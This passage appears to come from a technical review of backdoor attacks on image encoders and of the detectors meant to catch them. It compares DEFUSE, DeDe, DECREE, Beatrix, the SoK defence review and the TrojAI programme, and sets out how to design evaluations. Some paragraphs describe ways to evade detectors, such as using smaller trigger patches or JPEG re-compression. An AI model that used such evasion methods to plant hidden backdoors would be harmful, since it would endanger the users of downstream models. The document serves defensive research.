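4. Embed both the original and the generated picture with a trusted encoder, DINOv2, and calculate the cosine similarity. Flag the image if it is below a threshold, 0.1 by default.

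An embedding leaves out details such as the exact position of a ship, so even a good reconstruction of a clean image differs from the original in most pixels. When Chen and colleagues used pixel differences as the score, the AUROC was 0.735 on CLIP Backdoor, 0.605 on CTRL and 0.689 on BadEncoder. With DINOv2 similarity, it was 0.997, 0.902 and 0.931.

The main results use another metric, AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged images that carry the trigger, and recall is the true positive rate. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses scores the share of triggered images in the test, which seems to have been about half. DEFUSE scored between 0.81 and 0.96 on seven attacks. Based on the published recall and precision, its false positive rate would have been about 8% to 23%, similar to that of BackdoorIDS.

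In a harder test, closer to what someone cleaning a dataset would face, only 1% of the images carried a trigger and each defence could remove at most 10% of the data. Removing 10% of the images at random would therefore catch 10% of the triggered ones on average.

| Defence | BadEncoder | CLIP Backdoor | BadCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeDe | 15.9% | 16.0% | 9.3% |
| DBCL | 13.6% | 93.8% | 19.5% |
| DEFUSE | 39.4% | 92.6% | 73.4% |
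| DEFUSE with an added classifier | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

DBCL is a 2025 detector for CLIP that looks for images whose embeddings have unusually few neighbours. DEFUSE found the most triggered images in two of the three cases, but the BadEncoder attack still succeeded 87.9% of the time after the detected images were removed. Adding a classifier, an idea borrowed from PatchSearch, solved the problem in all three cases. But the classifier needs 10,000 clean images, which weakens the claim that DEFUSE requires little prior knowledge.

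Chen and colleagues checked whether a generator fine-tuned on ImageNet works on unfamiliar images. The AUROC was 0.90 on chest X-rays, 0.98 on photographs of skin lesions, and 0.95 and 0.96 on two sets of aerial images. The false positive rate on the X-rays was 17%. They found that the best threshold varies with how well the model reconstructs clean images, so a user should calibrate the threshold rather than keep it at 0.1.

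DEFUSE was also tested against an attacker who knows the whole detector and adds faint noise to each triggered image, up to 16 brightness levels per pixel, to make the generated picture look more like the original. This lowered the AUROC to 0.78. Adding random noise to the incoming images raised it to 0.90. The published scores come from only 50 images, and the attacker did not adapt to the random noise.

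### Attacks against detectors

The table shows results for the attacks that several papers share, plus INACTIVE. Paired percentages are true and false positive rates. Chen and colleagues' June 2026 figures are ranges over seven attacks in the image-only columns and two in the CLIP columns. A dash means there is no result.

| Detector | Tested by | Metric | BadEncoder | DRUPE | CTRL | INACTIVE | CLIP Backdoor | BadCLIP |
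|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DECREE, per image | *DeDe* | AUROC | 0.362 | 0.344 | – | – | 0.348 | – |
| DECREE, per image | Chen and colleagues, August 2026 | AUPRC | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.60 | – | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| ASSET | *DeDe* | AUROC | 0.978 | 0.858 | 0.799 | – | 0.555 | 0.773 |
| Beatrix | Zhang and colleagues | Rates | 99.8% / 4.8% | – | – | 0% / 4.8% | – | – |
| Beatrix | Chen and colleagues, June 2026 | AUROC | 0.89–1.00 | 0.89–1.00 | 0.89–1.00 | – | 0.41–0.76 | 0.41–0.76 |
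| PatchProcessing | Huang and colleagues | Rates | 84.3% / 22.7% | 74.7% / 25.1% | – | – | – | 83.0% / 26.8% |
| DeDe | *DeDe* | AUROC | 0.981 | 0.997 | 0.912 | – | 1.0 | 0.925 |
| DeDe, trained on STL-10 | *DeDe* | AUROC | 0.993 | 0.976 | 0.911 | – | 1.0 | 0.798 |
| DeDe, trained on STL-10 | Huang and colleagues | Rates | 89.0% / 18.5% | 69.9% / 20.9% | – | – | – | 55.1% / 28.0% |
| DeDe | Chen and colleagues, June 2026 | AUROC | 0.65–0.93 | 0.65–0.93 | 0.65–0.93 | – | 0.68–0.69 | 0.68–0.69 |
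| DeDe | Chen and colleagues, August 2026 | AUPRC | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.46 | – | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| BackdoorIDS | Huang and colleagues | Rates | 95.8% / 17.4% | 82.8% / 19.2% | – | – | – | 95.8% / 25.8% |
| Platonic Defense | Chen and colleagues, June 2026 | AUROC | 0.84–1.00 | 0.84–1.00 | 0.84–1.00 | – | 0.94–0.95 | 0.94–0.95 |
| DEFUSE | Chen and colleagues, August 2026 | AUPRC | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.84 | – | 0.96 | 0.90 |
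| Outcome | | | Evaded Neural Cleanse, later caught | Evaded DECREE, later caught | Evaded DECREE, later caught | Evaded a panel, not retested | Mostly caught from the start | Evaded DECREE, later caught |

BadEncoder went undetected in Jia and colleagues' tests in 2021, but Beatrix detected it in 2022. CTRL is outside DECREE's scope, but ASSET detected it in 2023. The narrower claims about evading DECREE still hold, since nobody has shown that it flags DRUPE or CTRL, but it is no longer true that defenders have no way to find these attacks.

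Beatrix is also older than DRUPE. In Chen and colleagues' June test, it detected the triggered images of every image-only attack, including DRUPE, with an AUROC of at least 0.89. Their encoder was a vision transformer, so the result might not hold for the smaller networks in other DRUPE tests. But it suggests that an attack can evade one detector and still be caught by another that was already available.

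INACTIVE has the longest-standing claim in the table only because none of the four newer papers includes it in its main comparison. Those comparisons also leave out IPBA and GhostEncoder. All three attacks use faint triggers that differ from image to image, and there are no published figures for any of the newer detectors on these attacks. The mismatch argument suggests that DEFUSE and the Platonic Defense should catch INACTIVE, because an image of a ship with the trigger added still gets a truck-like embedding. Running either detector on a released INACTIVE encoder would test this.

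### Different numbers for the same detector

DeDe is the only one of the four that other teams have tested, and it did worse in every retest. One of the largest gaps is on CLIP Backdoor, where the original paper reports an AUROC of 1.0 and Chen and colleagues reported an AUPRC of 0.59 in August. The different metrics can't explain the gap, because a detector that ranks every triggered image above every clean one gets 1.0 on both.

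Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to image size. They state that the original DeDe paper used 64-by-64 images, while they used 224-by-224 images, and that DeDe's reconstructions get worse at the higher resolution. This could explain part of the gap for BadEncoder and DRUPE, which the DeDe paper tested at 32 by 32. It doesn't explain the gap for CLIP, because the DeDe paper also used 224-by-224 images there.

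The gap may come from the attack or from how Chen and colleagues ran DeDe. The two CLIP Backdoor encoders came from different code: the DeDe paper used the version that Feng and colleagues re-created, whereas Chen and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP themselves with a 50-by-50 trigger. Chen and colleagues may also have trained the decoder differently. Running their copy of DeDe on one of the encoders from the original paper would have been a useful positive control. A score near 1.0 would have meant that the encoders explained the gap, and a lower score would have meant that the problem was in their copy.

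The CTRL result has a more specific explanation. The DeDe paper used CTRL to attack a small ResNet and adjusted the detector to the attack. Chen and colleagues attacked a CLIP encoder, on which the backdoor worked only 63.6% of the time, and don't mention any adjustment. Some of their triggered images may have had nearly normal embeddings, which a detector that relies on embeddings could not be expected to flag.

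BadCLIP results are harder to compare because papers describe its trigger differently. The DeDe paper lists the trigger as invisible, while Huang and colleagues describe it as an optimised patch. If they tested different versions, their results are for different attacks.

The same problem affects DBCL, even between two papers from largely the same team. On DRUPE, it had an AUPRC of 0.79 in the August paper, but in the June paper, which calls it DetectCLIP, its AUROC was no higher than 0.60 on any image-only attack. One paper used a ResNet-18 encoder and the other a vision transformer. The June AUROC was 0.14 or lower on three of the seven attacks, and 0.00 on one. A score of 0.00 means that every triggered image was rated less suspicious than every clean one, so reversing the rule would have produced a perfect detector. DBCL flags images with few close neighbours, but the triggered images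 in those encoders probably formed a dense cluster. An informed defender could flag both extremes, as with Beatrix and INACTIVE.

### How the papers reran DECREE and a relative of STRIP

DECREE classifies encoders, not images, so both papers that included it had to adapt it. The DeDe paper scored each image by how much its matching area differed from the pattern that DECREE's search had found. The resulting AUROCs, 0.34 to 0.36, are worse than guessing. A triggered image should look more like the pattern than a clean one does, so these scores would make sense if the paper had counted a large difference as suspicious. Counting a small difference as suspicious would give 0.64 to 0.66.

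Chen and colleagues' August paper reports an AUPRC of 0.95 for DECREE on CLIP Backdoor, but 0.48 on BadEncoder, where its recall was 0.1%. In Feng and colleagues' evaluation, DECREE caught every encoder backdoored with BadEncoder, so the low score means only that the conversion failed, not that DECREE can't detect the attack.

DeDe also reports whether DECREE flagged each encoder as backdoored, which is the fairer test. DECREE flagged BadEncoder and CLIP Backdoor but missed DRUPE, CTRL and BadCLIP. These results are consistent with the original ones, but they cover only one encoder per attack, so they can't give a detection rate.

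None of the four papers' main comparisons includes the original STRIP or STRIP-Cl. Huang and colleagues tested PatchProcessing instead. It caught 82.97% of BadCLIP's triggered images on a vision transformer but 63.11% on a ResNet. They attribute the difference to convolutional networks performing poorly on images with missing or shuffled patches. PatchProcessing also flagged between 23% and 32% of clean images. Its two thresholds should reject at most about a fifth of clean images, so they may not have suited the test images.

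### What the detector papers criticise in each other

Huang and colleagues argue that DeDe depends on its training images resembling the encoder's own pre-training data. The evidence in the DeDe paper is mixed. Switching to STL-10 images lowered the AUROC on BadCLIP from 0.925 to 0.798 but barely changed it for the other attacks. The switch was an easy one for the encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10, because STL-10 is so similar to CIFAR-10.

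Huang and colleagues also trained the decoder on STL-10, but made the task harder by testing BadEncoder and DRUPE on images of house numbers and traffic signs, which look very different from STL-10's animals and vehicles. A decoder that has never seen a traffic sign will probably reconstruct one poorly even from a clean embedding. That would explain why false positives rose to 18.5% and 20.9%, from the 2.8% and 7.9% that DeDe's inventors had measured with the same training set. So the criticism seems fair, although the decoder may need images like the ones it will check, not necessarily images like the pre-training data.

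Chen and colleagues make a different criticism in their August paper, arguing that the uncovered pieces of an image help DeDe's decoder so much that it learns to ignore the embedding. They tested this on 32-by-32 images of traffic signs with triggers of several sizes. With a trigger 4 pixels wide, DeDe's AUROC dropped to 0.824, while the attack still succeeded 96% of the time. An attacker who knows the defender uses DeDe could therefore benefit from choosing a smaller patch.

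Nobody has yet examined the three 2026 detectors in this way, since neither of Chen and colleagues' papers compares its method with the other or with BackdoorIDS. All the published scores for these detectors come from the people who designed them, as DeDe's did before other teams ran it. Huang and colleagues report that, on a CLIP encoder with a vision transformer, their BackdoorIDS detector stopped recognising BadCLIP's triggered images when JPEG compression reduced their quality below 40 on a scale of 100. If the trigger still works at that quality, an attacker could evade the detector by saving the image again at that quality.

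## Two large-scale tests of backdoor defences

Almost every result so far comes from a team testing its own attack or detector, usually on a few encoders. Two larger efforts had less at stake in any one result. One, a review, reran published defences thousands of times. In the other, a US government programme, research teams submitted detectors and the organisers scored them on hidden models. Neither tested encoders, so their numbers don't apply directly here, but both measured how much a detector's performance changes with the setting.

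### What 183 defence papers tested

In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of review), Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) analysed 183 papers that propose backdoor defences. They took 181 from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025, and added the papers on STRIP and Fine-Pruning, which appeared elsewhere but are among the three defences that new papers most often use for comparison.

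About 58% of the papers included a test against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and tries to get around it. The share was 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. This count contradicts the review's introduction, which says that defences are "almost never" tested this way. The count is more reliable because it comes from a spreadsheet covering every paper.

Over 73% of the defences were evaluated on the small ten-class datasets MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K. The review's conclusion instead gives 73% as the share evaluated *only* on MNIST or CIFAR-10. This much stronger claim is probably a mistake, because most of the papers used three datasets.

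Only 9 of the 183 papers reported how stealthy the attacks were. An attack can be hard to detect in the image, in the network's internal features or in its weights, but few attacks are well hidden in all three. Stopping five attacks that use visible patches is therefore closer to passing one test than five. The attacks were also old, with the newest of the five most common dating from 2021.

Attack papers use detectors from this literature. If a detector's inventors tested it only on small images with visible patches, it may fail on a larger network for reasons unrelated to the new attack.

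### Rerunning the defences

Abad and colleagues then ran their own experiments, using each defence's published code at its default settings. The abstract gives the number of defences as 16, but the list of contributions gives it as 15. The table of defences has 15 rows, one of which covers two methods, so 16 is probably right.

They trained four kinds of network (ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16) on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The five attacks were

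- BadNets, which stamps a patch on the image
- Blended, which lays a faint picture over it
- WaNet, which warps it slightly
- AdvDoor, which adds a pattern that also fools clean networks
- Narcissus, which leaves the poisoned training images with their correct labels.

The attacker poisoned between 0.5% and 20% of the training images, except in some runs, which had no attack. There were over 3,000 runs. The main comparison covers 2,798 of them, which took more than 170 days of computing.

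Most of these defences try to remove the backdoor or filter out the triggered images, so the results are attack success rates and accuracies. The table gives these results for seven defences, averaged over the networks and attacks. The accuracies without a defence are averages of the four networks' published figures.

| Defence | CIFAR-100, no attack: accuracy | CIFAR-100, 1% poisoned: attack success / accuracy | ImageNet-1K, no attack: accuracy | ImageNet-1K, 1% poisoned: attack success / accuracy |
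|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | – | 69.4% | – |
| Metasift | 12.6% | 22.7% / 12.3% | 70.9% | 0.2% / 70.8% |
| PDB | 71.6% | 36.7% / 64.8% | did not finish | did not finish |
| NAD | 68.3% | 33.2% / 64.5% | 0.1% | 50.0% / 0.1% |
| Trap and Replace | 55.3% | 18.1% / 55.2% | 14.7% | 2.9% / 14.6% |
| I-BAU | 39.6% | 24.6% / 40.2% | 1.2% | 0.9% / 2.1% |
| BadExpert | 82.4% | 73.9% / 82.1% | 78.7% | 57.3% / 76.8% |
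| Spectral Signatures | 69.1% | 63.5% / 57.9% | 0.1% | 84.6% / 16.0% |

Metasift, which looks for a clean subset of the training data, was the only defence that worked on ImageNet-1K. It cut the attack success rate to 1% or less on all four networks and preserved accuracy. The others either left the backdoor working or ruined the classifier, and three of them, including PDB, did not finish within ten hours. But Metasift was one of the worst defences on CIFAR-100, where it reduced accuracy to about 12%.

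Some of the attack success rates on ImageNet-1K do not measure a backdoor. A classifier that assigns every image to the same one of the 1,000 classes has an accuracy of 0.1%. Its attack success rate is 100% if that class is the attacker's and 0% otherwise. NAD's average of 50.0% fits this explanation, as does the 57.1% (four runs out of seven) of a defence called Reback. Both had similar rates on unattacked models.

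The defences often made clean models less accurate too. On CIFAR-100, 11 of the 13 defences in the main comparison lowered an unattacked classifier's accuracy by at least eight percentage points. BadExpert's accuracies are higher than those without a defence, probably because its averages leave out networks on which it failed. Most of the 183 papers do not discuss how their defence affects a clean model.

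The results also depended on the type of network and trigger. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace lowered the attack success rate to about 7% on DenseNet-121 but only to about 51% on the vision transformer. PDB and NAD reduced the success rate of simple triggers, such as patches, to 1% or less. Against Narcissus, the best usable result was a 22% attack success rate at 53% accuracy, from Trap and Replace.

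Some of the attacks barely worked even without a defence. AdvDoor succeeded at most 6% of the time on MNIST and less than 0.1% on ImageNet-1K, and Narcissus never exceeded 2% on either. Abad and colleagues sensibly left these cases out of their ImageNet-1K and MNIST charts, so those charts give little information about the newer attacks in the test.

They also repeated one experiment ten times, using BadNets on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of them. Most attack papers report a single run, which in this experiment could have made the same defence look good or bad.

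### What happened to Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse, a detector that looks for a class with an unusually small trigger, is on the list of 16 defences but not in the 2,798 runs. The review doesn't explain why, but the likely reason is that the main comparison needs an attack success rate after the defence, and a detector only reports whether it found a backdoor.

It appears instead in a small case study with two other detectors, Unicorn and BAN, on MNIST and CIFAR-100. Abad and colleagues poisoned ten models and checked whether the detectors identified them. They do not state whether they poisoned ten in all or ten for each combination of network and attack. Across networks, the detectors caught BadNets and AdvDoor where those attacks had worked, but missed Narcissus. They did slightly better on ResNet-18.

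These results appear as a chart without a table of rates, and the description mentions no clean models. The review recommends that every paper report how a defence behaves without a backdoor, yet its own test of detectors seems to have no false positive rate. Several of the same researchers also developed BAN, so its comparison with Neural Cleanse is not independent.

Neural Cleanse was not tested on ImageNet-1K, so the review supports only the conclusion that Neural Cleanse can still find a working patch backdoor in several kinds of classifier. The review does not establish how reliable the method is on larger datasets.

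### How this changes the reading of an attack paper

Suppose a paper presents a new attack on ImageNet-1K classifiers and reports that it still succeeds 85% of the time after Spectral Signatures. In the review, much older attacks succeeded 84.6% of the time on average after the same defence, so a patch from 2017 might have done as well.

On CIFAR-100, the defence incompatibility clustering would be just as weak a test, since it left BadNets with a success rate of 93.8%. But PDB and NAD nearly eliminated BadNets there, so a new attack that survived either of them would have outperformed BadNets against that defence.

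The positive control in an attack paper therefore has to use the same dataset, network and code as the attack being tested. A defence's published success in another setting is not enough, because its performance can reverse completely between two datasets, as Metasift's did. The BadEncoder rows in the INACTIVE paper's Beatrix test provided this kind of control for encoders.

Abad and colleagues make eleven recommendations, addressed mostly to the designers of defences. Several apply equally to attack papers:

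- Publish the code.
- Choose datasets, networks and attacks that differ from each other, instead of adding more of the same kind.
- Include simple attacks as well as the hardest ones.
- Report what the defence does when there is no backdoor.
- Repeat the runs and report the spread.

They recommend that researchers comparing defences use default settings or, if they tune any defence, put the same effort into tuning all of them. This is fair when comparing a new defence with old ones, but in an attack paper, leaving all the detectors at their defaults can favour the attack. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that their own use of defaults probably underestimates several defences.

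They also recommend always testing a defence against an adaptive attacker, although their experiments used the same five attacks against every defence. Adaptive testing would have meant designing 16 new attacks, one for each defence.

### What carries over to encoders

All the models in the review were classifiers trained with labels, and none of the attacks started from a backdoored encoder. Eight of the 16 defences work on the training data or during training, so someone who has downloaded an encoder cannot use them. These include Metasift, the only defence that succeeded on ImageNet-1K. The other eight start from a trained classifier, so a user could run them on a downstream classifier, but they would have the same limitation as Neural Cleanse when the attacker's class is not among the user's.

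The review's percentages are therefore no guide to how often a detector will catch a backdoored encoder. Detection rates still depend on the dataset and the network, though, and there is little reason to expect backdoored encoders to be easier to detect. Abbasi and colleagues conclude in their survey that many classic tools work on reusable patches but struggle with triggers that change from image to image and with backdoors that arrive through a pre-trained encoder. They base this judgment on other people's papers rather than a new experiment, but it matches the results for IPBA and INACTIVE.

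### How TrojAI hid its test models

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced the TrojAI programme in 2019 and launched it in 2020. The standards institute NIST ran the tests. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the design and results. Its authors include the organisers and the teams that built the detectors, so it is not an outside assessment.

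TrojAI assumed that a buyer receives a finished model from a supplier and has to decide whether to trust it. The programme ran in rounds, each devoted to one kind of model, such as image classifiers or language models. A typical detection round worked like this:

1. The organisers train a large set of models, about half of them with a backdoor, and divide them into training, test and holdout sets.
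2. They publish the training models, and the teams use them to build their detectors.
3. Each team packages its detector as a program that runs without supervision and sends it to NIST, which runs it on machines cut off from the internet.
4. For every hidden test model, the detector returns the probability that the model has a backdoor. The score appears on a public leaderboard, and the team can try again about twelve hours later.
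5. The organisers run some of the detectors on the holdout models as well.

Step 5 guards against a subtle form of cheating that may be unintentional. A team that submits dozens of times can keep whatever changes raise its test score, gradually fitting its detector to test models it has never seen. Its holdout score would then be worse than its test score.

NIST decided against sending out the test models and asking for answers, because people might have solved some cases by hand and the aim was an automatic detector.

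The organisers made 19,264 models in total for the rounds. The image-classification round of February 2021 had 1,007 training models, 288 test models and 288 holdout models. If half of the test models were clean and a detector raised no false alarms on them, the upper bound on its false positive rate would be about 2%, by the same calculation that gave 22% for DECREE's 12 clean CLIP encoders.

Clean models needed as much care as backdoored ones. False positives were a major problem throughout the programme, because a badly trained classifier that often confuses two classes closely resembles one with a backdoor. The organisers therefore required high accuracy and tried to make the models resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs that can fool a network even if it has no backdoor. Even so, the teams had to add filters to remove false positives.

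The backdoors varied more than in most attack papers. A model could have up to four triggers. Some were coloured shapes that worked only on one class, in one place or in one colour. Others changed the colours of the whole image, like a photo filter. To prevent a model from reacting to the shape alone, the organisers also put triggers on images of other classes and left their labels unchanged.

### Two ways of scoring a detector

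The early rounds used cross-entropy, which punishes a detector according to how much probability it gave to the wrong answer. If p is the probability that the detector assigns to a backdoor,

penalty for a backdoored model = −ln(p)

penalty for a clean model = −ln(1 − p)

and the score is the average over all models. Lower is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.693. The target in early rounds was about half of that, 0.345, which a detector would reach by giving the right answer a probability of 71% every time.

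A single confident mistake carries a large penalty. Calling a clean model 90% likely to be backdoored gives a penalty of 2.3, and calling it 100% likely gives an infinite one. The teams soon learned to avoid extreme answers, and they spent a lot of time adjusting probabilities instead of improving detection. The programme later made AUROC its main metric.

AUROC and cross-entropy can disagree sharply. A detector that assigns a probability of 0.51 to every backdoored model and 0.49 to every clean one has a perfect AUROC of 1, because it ranks all the models correctly, but its cross-entropy is 0.673, hardly better than guessing. DECREE's result on CLIP was a milder case, with perfect ranking but three misses at the published threshold.

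For rounds that tested repairs, the organisers combined two questions into a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the attack success rate removed) × (share of the accuracy kept)

For example, a repair that eliminates the backdoor but lowers accuracy from 70% to 7% scores 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. Most of the ImageNet-1K results in the review would also have scored poorly, because their low attack success rate came with a useless classifier.

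### How the detectors did on hidden models

Detectors could do very well on hidden models. *Cassandra* (2020) reproduces the leaderboard of an early image round as it stood on 10 June 2020. The paper's own detector led with a cross-entropy of 0.1601 and an AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.2882 and 0.956 for another team. The competition was still in progress, and the paper's authors had an interest in showing the leaderboard at a time when they were ahead.

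Detectors' scores on the training models often differed widely from their scores on the hidden models. Reese and colleagues studied this gap by running all the detectors from the February 2021 round on the training models and the two hidden sets, test and holdout. The Perspecta-PurdueRutgers team's second, third and fourth submissions scored very well on the training models and poorly on both hidden sets. Its fifth did worse on the training models but well enough on the hidden ones to beat the round's target. Another team's last submission also did worse on the training models and better on the hidden ones.

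The test scores were not much better than the holdout scores, so the teams had apparently not fitted their detectors to the test set by resubmitting. They had over-fitted to the training models, the only ones they could examine. Anyone who had judged the early submissions on the training models alone, as a detector paper without hidden models must, would have picked the wrong version.

Detectors also performed worse when the organisers ran them on another round's models. One team's December 2020 detector did well in its own round but poorly on the August 2020 and February 2021 models, although all three rounds used image classifiers. Perspecta-PurdueRutgers did better over time, and some of its February 2021 detectors also worked well on the August models and reasonably on the December ones.

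An average score can hide this kind of weakness. While preparing a round on malware classifiers, the organisers tried an existing detection method that reached an AUROC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 on one type of attack. A flaw in the test can make detection too easy. In an early round with language models, the backdoored models had been trained on their trigger phrases so many times that they completed them after the first word, so a detector could find a trigger by prompting the model.

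Reese and colleagues found that trigger inversion, the family that includes Neural Cleanse and DECREE, was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models, but it was slow. The main alternative, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running any images through it. It was fast and worked best on small models, when there were reference models to compare with.

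Even 19,264 models are a small fraction of those possible. For the February 2021 round, the organisers estimated that the settings they controlled allowed about 900 million models, of which they could analyse about 300. They also had to make simplifying choices, and caution that their analysis of which settings matter is based on this sparse sample.

### No round for encoders

Reese and colleagues list 27 datasets, none of which consists of image encoders. The rounds covered image classification, object detection, text tasks, large language models, reinforcement learning and cybersecurity. BadEncoder appears only in the literature review, as one of the first attacks on self-supervised learning.

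Training time is one likely obstacle to a similar test of encoders. A simple TrojAI image classifier took 5 to 10 hours to train on a fast graphics processor, whereas Feng and colleagues report that contrastive training of one backdoored encoder takes up to 48 hours. At that rate, an encoder round as large as the one in February 2021 would take a single machine more than eight years.

BadEncoder's attacker fine-tunes a clean encoder. Making every test model this way from the same encoder would take much less compute than training each one from scratch, but it could make the test too easy. The TrojAI organisers trained models from scratch where they could, because fine-tuned copies of one model have similar weights and a detector can look for odd changes from the original. They found that weight analysis was well suited to fine-tuned models and that trigger inversion was better on models trained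 from scratch. A test of encoder detectors would need both kinds of model.

The weakness of fine-tuned copies could help a real user. If a suspicious encoder appears to be a modified version of a well-known public one, the user can download the original and compare the weights. None of the attack papers discussed earlier includes this check in its panel.

A detector that learns from example models is harder to transfer. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), which applies a simple classifier to the weights, used only TrojAI rounds with at least 40 training models per network type. A user with one downloaded encoder is unlikely to have 40 similar ones already known to be clean or backdoored, and the MNTD experiments on BadEncoder had the same difficulty.

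Detectors that need no such examples, including DECREE, DeDe and the three from 2026, would be easy to submit to a round of this kind. TrojAI's results suggest that some of their published scores would be lower on hidden encoders, but not by how much.

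## Designing a panel evaluation: detectors, controls, thresholds and sample sizes

A team with one new attack can copy most of what made the TrojAI tests informative, though it cannot build thousands of hidden models. The table compares the designs of the main evaluations described so far.

| Evaluation | Detectors | Controls | Models | Threshold | What the defender knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
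| BadEncoder (Jia and colleagues) | Neural Cleanse, MNTD, PatchGuard | Clean models, for MNTD only | 3 classifiers for Neural Cleanse; 20 classifiers and 6 encoders for MNTD | Published | Nothing, except the attack's code for MNTD on encoders |
| DECREE (Feng and colleagues) | DECREE; Neural Cleanse and ABS for comparison | 111 clean encoders | 444 encoders | Fixed at 0.1 | Only that triggers are small and fixed |
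| GhostEncoder (Wang and colleagues) | STRIP, STRIP-Cl, the repair stage of SSL-Cleanse | BadEncoder | 2 pre-training datasets, 3 tasks each | Unclear | The real triggers, for SSL-Cleanse |
| IPBA | Neural Cleanse, DECREE, STRIP, Grad-CAM | A clean model, for Grad-CAM only | 6 encoders | Published, or none | Nothing |
| INACTIVE (Zhang and colleagues) | The same four, Beatrix, ASSET | BadEncoder, for Beatrix only | 6 encoders; 2 per attack for Beatrix | Published; about 5% false positives for Beatrix | The attack's colour space, for a defence that adds noise |
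| DeDe, BackdoorIDS, Platonic Defense, DEFUSE | The new detector and several older ones | Several attacks for each detector | Few encoders per attack | Varies; some papers report only AUROC | Mostly nothing; DeDe was tuned to CTRL |
| Review by Abad and colleagues | 16 defences | Runs without an attack | Over 3,000 runs | Published | Nothing |
| TrojAI (Reese and colleagues) | Entries from several teams | About half of the models clean | 19,264 models | Each team's own probabilities | Example models of the same kind |

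No evaluation in the table has every useful feature. Feng and colleagues used many clean encoders but kept only strong backdoors. Only TrojAI hid its test models from the people whose detectors it scored.

### The claim and the threat model

Haze is a hypothetical new attack whose trigger shifts every pixel by at most 6 brightness levels out of 255, in a pattern that differs from image to image. The attacker takes a clean encoder, adds the backdoor and republishes the result, as in BadEncoder. Haze's inventors want to claim that it "evades existing defences".

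That phrase could mean several things, each needing different evidence. The narrowest reading is that DECREE, at its published threshold, does not flag Haze encoders. Supporting it requires working backdoors, a working copy of DECREE and enough encoders. A stronger reading is that DECREE's score contains no information about the backdoor. Supporting this also requires clean encoders for comparison. The broadest reading is that Haze evades every detector in the literature, including any that a defender might retune. A panel of four detectors can easily refute this reading but can't establish it.

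The threat model determines which tests belong in the panel. A user who downloads a Haze encoder does not have the pre-training data that ASSET and PatchSearch need, so the panel should leave them out. If the inventors also claim that Haze works through data poisoning, the panel should include both detectors, because the victim is then the person training the encoder. If the attacker started from a well-known public encoder, the panel should include a comparison of the weights with the original. The claim should also specify whether the encoder was inspected before or after fine-tuning, because a backdoor can be dormant when the user downloads an encoder and become active after ordinary fine-tuning, as Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) found in *Poison-then-Hide*.

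### Detectors that could catch it

The panel should include detectors for the encoder, the downstream classifier and individual images, which are all the places a defender can look. Reese and colleagues similarly concluded from TrojAI that robust security needs defences at every stage of the supply chain. This coverage is still not enough if Haze falls outside the scope of every detector on the panel.

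| Detector | Inspects | What it expects of a backdoor | Does Haze fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECREE | Encoder | A small pattern makes all embeddings alike | No |
| Neural Cleanse | Downstream classifier | A small pattern moves every image into one class | No |
| STRIP | Single image | The trigger still works after blending | Doubtful |
| Beatrix | Single image | Triggered images activate unusual combinations of features | Yes |
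| DEFUSE | Single image | The embedding does not match the picture | Yes |

With only the top three rows, Haze would probably pass, and a reader could have predicted that from its description. Beatrix and DEFUSE make the test worth running because either could embarrass the inventors. (A team that can't run DEFUSE's diffusion model could use BackdoorIDS, the lighter detector by Huang and colleagues.)

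DECREE and Neural Cleanse are still worth including, because many users will run them and the prediction that they will miss the backdoor could be wrong. It was wrong when DECREE flagged CLIP encoders backdoored with two kinds of whole-image trigger. Grad-CAM heatmaps can be included as illustrations.

### Controls and thresholds

The Haze paper's evaluation starts with 30 clean encoders of the same architecture, each pre-trained from a different random start. Each is used to make one Haze encoder and one BadEncoder encoder with the usual white square trigger, which gives 90 encoders in total. Ten of the Haze encoders target a traffic sign from GTSRB, ten a digit from SVHN and ten a truck from STL-10, and the BadEncoder encoders are split the same way. Each clean encoder serves as the control for the two backdoored encoders made from it, so the same 30 pre-training runs supply all three groups.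 Comparing each backdoored encoder with its own control also measures how far the attack moves each score more precisely than comparing unrelated encoders.

The white-square trigger is the right positive control for DECREE. Beatrix and DEFUSE also need a control with a faint trigger, which the INACTIVE paper's Beatrix test lacked. CTRL's trigger is a candidate, but when Zhang and colleagues planted it in CIFAR-10 encoders, the backdoor worked only 40.91% of the time on SVHN and 16.85% on STL-10. Only the GTSRB version, which nearly always worked, could serve as a control. A paper therefore has to report attack success on the same encoders it scanned.

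Clean accuracy belongs in the same table. Abad and colleagues found that only about 48% of the defence papers at AI conferences and 39% at security conferences reported it.

The threshold should come from clean encoders of the same kind. Suppose the defender has n of them and flags any encoder that looks more suspicious than all n. If a new encoder is also clean, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so

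false positive rate = 1 ÷ (n + 1)

With 19 clean encoders this rate is 5%, and reaching 1% takes 99. DECREE's evaluation had 12 clean CLIP encoders, so this rule would have given a rate of about 7.7%. For Haze, 30 clean encoders are available, but the test should leave out the one from which the encoder under test was made, because a real user would not have it. That leaves 29, for a rate of 3.3%.

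Leaving out one encoder at a time also means testing each clean encoder against a threshold set using the other 29. The false positive rate is then actually measured, which it probably was not in INACTIVE's Beatrix test.

The paper should still give the result at the published threshold, since most users will apply that one. Pooling different kinds of encoder under one threshold slightly lowered AUROC even in DECREE's own evaluation. It was 0.998 across all 444 encoders, but 0.999 for CIFAR-10 and 1.000 for both ImageNet and CLIP when each group was evaluated separately. The gap is small because all the backdoors tested were strong. It would probably be larger for an attack like Haze, whose scores may lie closer to the clean ones.

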